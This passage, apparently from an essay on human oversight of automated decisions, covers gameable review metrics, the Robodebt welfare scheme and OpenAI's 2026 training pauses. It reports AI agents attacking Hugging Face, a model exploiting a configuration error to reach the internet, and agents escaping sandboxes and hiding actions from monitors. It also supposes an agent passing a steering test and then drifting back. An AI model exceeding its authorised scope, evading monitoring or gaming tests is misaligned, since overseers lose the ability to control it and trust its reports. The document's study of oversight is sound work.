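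METR's autumn assessment was heavily redacted, and a planned check of how much computing went to safety dropped out of its scope midway, according to Pistillo and colleagues. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the company's revisions, and explained how the two differed, so readers can see what changed after an outsider commented. Agreeing to publish each test's scope beforehand would help in the same way, because nobody could then quietly drop an awkward part.

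Some results would be unsafe to publish in detail, because a list of the flaws that reviewers miss would also show people how to get past review. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive measures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies' secrets but would hide a single laboratory whose reviewers approved nearly everything.

### When people aim at the measure

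A common objection is that people who know how they are measured will try to score well instead of doing what the measure was meant to track. A reviewer who has to reject 2 per cent of proposals can pick them at random. A company can shorten its review times by letting AI close flags that nobody has read, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want flags closed this way counted separately. If developers train a model on the results of seeded tests, it may learn to recognise the tests.

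*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes having people make decisions at defined points chosen according to risk, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This seems a reasonable way to use evidence, but it gives a team that wants fewer approvals more reason to underreport problems. If the team judged reliability by override rates, a reviewer who rarely overrode an agent because they were tired would make it look ready for more autonomy.

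Override rates and review times are easy to improve without improving anything else, so they are poor grounds for giving a system more freedom. Seeded tests are harder to manipulate if outsiders keep changing the planted flaws and count the sound proposals that reviewers reject. The steering test, which changes the goal without warning, is the hardest to game because a system can pass only by following the new goal during the test. An agent that recognised the test could still follow the goal for a week and then drift back. The owner could guard against this by leaving the new goal in place and measuring again, unannounced, three months later.

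## Taking decisions back from machines

In the audit of discounts, the shop's software acted as if winning back a customer were worth £20, while the owner's stated policy valued it at £50. Once she knows this, she can adopt the software's policy as her own, rewrite its instructions, reserve some decisions for herself, or stop the software.

Adopting the policy makes sense if the software has found something she missed. Her £50 may have been a guess, and Intel's leaders did well by endorsing a change that their own accounting rule had largely produced. But adopting it also takes the least effort, so she should ask herself whether she would have approved £20 if a clerk had proposed it. If she does adopt it, she should tell her regulars, who may have relied on the old policy.

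Rewriting the instructions makes sense when the fault is in their wording or objective. The software stays fast, and one correction applies to every product. But the software still has to interpret the new text, so it needs testing again, and the new rule doesn't compensate anyone harmed by the old one.

Reserving a class of decisions works for choices she can recognise but can't describe in advance, such as the price of the wedding glasses. The class has to stay small enough for her to decide every case properly.

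Stopping the software is best when harm builds up faster than she can find its cause. She can still choose one of the other responses afterwards, but in the meantime she needs another way to set prices. If she saved the last price list she approved, she can restore it in a minute. Otherwise, pricing 2,000 products by hand at 30 seconds each will take her nearly 17 hours.

### How Robodebt changed who had to prove a debt

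Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare, then demanded the money back. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

By law, a person's benefit payment depended on her earnings in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year, and Robodebt's software averaged them across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. If her employer reported her pay as covering the whole year, the software would calculate her income as $1,000 in every fortnight. It could then calculate an overpayment for all 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing.

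The department had compared the same records for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch started an inquiry. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the person had to go online and disprove the figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Anyone who did not answer could automatically receive a debt and a 10 per cent penalty, even if the letter had gone to an old address.

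After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, opening as many cases each week as its officers had once reviewed in a year. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### Five years of warnings

The table draws on the Commission's overview and on a summary of its report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote for other officials. PM&C, the prime minister's department, has published that summary.

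| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was lawful, and Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Officials removed averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet |
| 2015 | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot did not respond | The department launched the scheme without properly evaluating the pilot |
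| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported wrong debts and a suicide, and the main welfare organisation wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme and adjusted the process |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was lawful | Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then explained it away |
| March 2017 | A tribunal found that averaging was not enough to prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and went on averaging |
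| August 2018 | Outside solicitors said in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | Officials never had the draft completed |

Several tribunal members set aside debts for the same reason, but each time the department corrected only that case, much as Meta had done with appeals over the Colombian cartoon. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people with averaged debts could not easily use them.

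Two women exposed the scheme by challenging their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case. But its lawyers also suggested seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. He advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The minister learned of this advice five weeks after the department received it, and three weeks later he announced that averaging alone would no longer be grounds for a debt. The second case ended in a settlement and a court declaration to the same effect.

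The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The government stopped relying on averaging alone almost three years later, and closed the scheme in June 2020. Holding people to account has taken even longer. Australia's national anti-corruption body published its investigation of six people in March 2026 (NACC, 2026), more than six years after the minister's announcement.

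### What the software caused and what officials chose

The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But the unlawful rule did not depend on the software. In July 2015, a year before the online system went live, the department began a manual programme that already relied heavily on averaging.

Officials could have used any of the four responses. To adopt averaging openly, they would have had to ask Parliament to change the law, as Social Services had advised. The Commission expected that such a bill would have met public and parliamentary opposition. Instead, Cabinet received a proposal stating that the department would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet therefore approved a policy that differed from the one some officials intended to apply.

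In 2017 officials required a person to act before the system calculated an averaged debt. But they kept the rule that made the debts wrong, and in the following years between 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations still used averaging. Officials could also suspend averaging, and did so for some unfinished reviews from February to August 2017 before resuming it.

Automation still mattered a great deal because it made a bad rule look worth adopting. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken officers 43 years to review at 20,000 files a year, and the promised savings depended on reviewing them with very few staff. But people chose this policy and hid it, so Robodebt is weak evidence that machines take strategy away from people. It is much stronger evidence that a government can keep the right to stop a system and still take years to do so.

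### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped much sooner when its systems went beyond what it had authorised. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI later said the hold had lasted until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

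In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had meanwhile reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The restart does not settle whether the company will release that model.

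During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found flaws that let them reach the internet, which the company says it fixed before resuming. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

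### Retained authority or only the power to stop

These pauses show that OpenAI could set priorities and limits as well as switch something off. It decided which work should resume first, giving priority to moving safety and alignment research into the more secure environments. It also changed what its models could access and how closely it monitored them. These choices changed what happened, which is the first condition for having kept strategy.

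The other two conditions are more doubtful. The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced its August safeguards, so those safeguards had not been enough. In both cases the company stopped its systems after they had gone too far, and it took much longer to notice the Medicare breach.

Restarting also requires more understanding than stopping, because anyone worried enough can order a halt, but whoever ends it has to judge whether the system is now safe. Much of the evidence for that judgement came from AI agents, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models. The company formally decides when to restart, but its real control over the decision depends on whether its staff can tell when those agents have missed something. Outsiders could help by measuring how often agents exceed their scope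 before and after each pause.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that slow reviews may push companies to give AI agents even the power to shut down other agents' work. That would save time, but a machine can intervene wrongly and make things worse, as the monitor on the healthcare platform did.

### What makes recovery costly

An organisation may no longer have the people to take the work back. YouTube could return some moderation to human reviewers in 2020 because it still had them. Robodebt's designers had planned for people to do almost everything online. When that failed, the government brought in contract and agency workers because it did not want to add permanent public servants. Some staff told the Commission that they felt unprepared for callers who were distressed or talked of suicide.

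Other decisions also come to depend on those a machine has made. Human Services passed Robodebt debts to private collectors, took money from tax refunds, charged interest and could stop some debtors from leaving the country. Reversing a debt properly meant undoing whatever had followed from it. The government had also counted on savings of $4.772 billion, which gave ministers a reason to continue the scheme. According to PM&C's published summary, the scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

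For a company, the biggest drawback of pausing may be that rivals continue. An 11-day pause matters little if the nearest competitor is three months behind, but it uses up most of a two-week lead. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this drawback grows as AI does more of the research, because companies expect an early advantage to compound. In *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a forum commenter quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI will act alone in the meantime. OpenAI has paused alone for days and weeks, which is weak evidence that it could hold back for a year. Two proposed American laws would give government departments emergency powers over AI, and an order that stopped every company at once would remove much of the drawback.

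Some drawbacks continue after the restart. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it monitored. It also said that the new security standards had significantly delayed research.

### What to keep before anything goes wrong

A principal needs a way to work without the machine, even one that handles far fewer cases. The Commission thought that the 20,000 files officers had reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the recoverable overpayments. Going back to those reviews would therefore have cost much less than the official savings figures implied. The principal should decide beforehand which cases matter most and keep enough people in practice to handle them.

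She also needs records of which rule and data produced each decision, or she won't know whom to compensate. The Australian government offered refunds to everyone whose debt rested wholly or partly on averaging, without first working out what each person owed. This probably let some people keep money they owed, but it spared hundreds of thousands of others from proving their earnings again.

Reports of problems must reach someone who is free to act on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended giving frontline staff better ways to report problems, publishing tribunal decisions, and giving an outside body the power to audit automated systems. It also recommended that Social Services complete any draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. That rule would have made it harder for the department to ignore the solicitors' draft of August 2018 for more than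 a year.

Deadlines work best if missing them stops the system. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A government could likewise suspend automated debts unless officials showed by a fixed date that a random sample matched manual calculations. Human Services had that comparison in 2014, before it sent the first letter, and more than 95 per cent of the debts would have failed that test.
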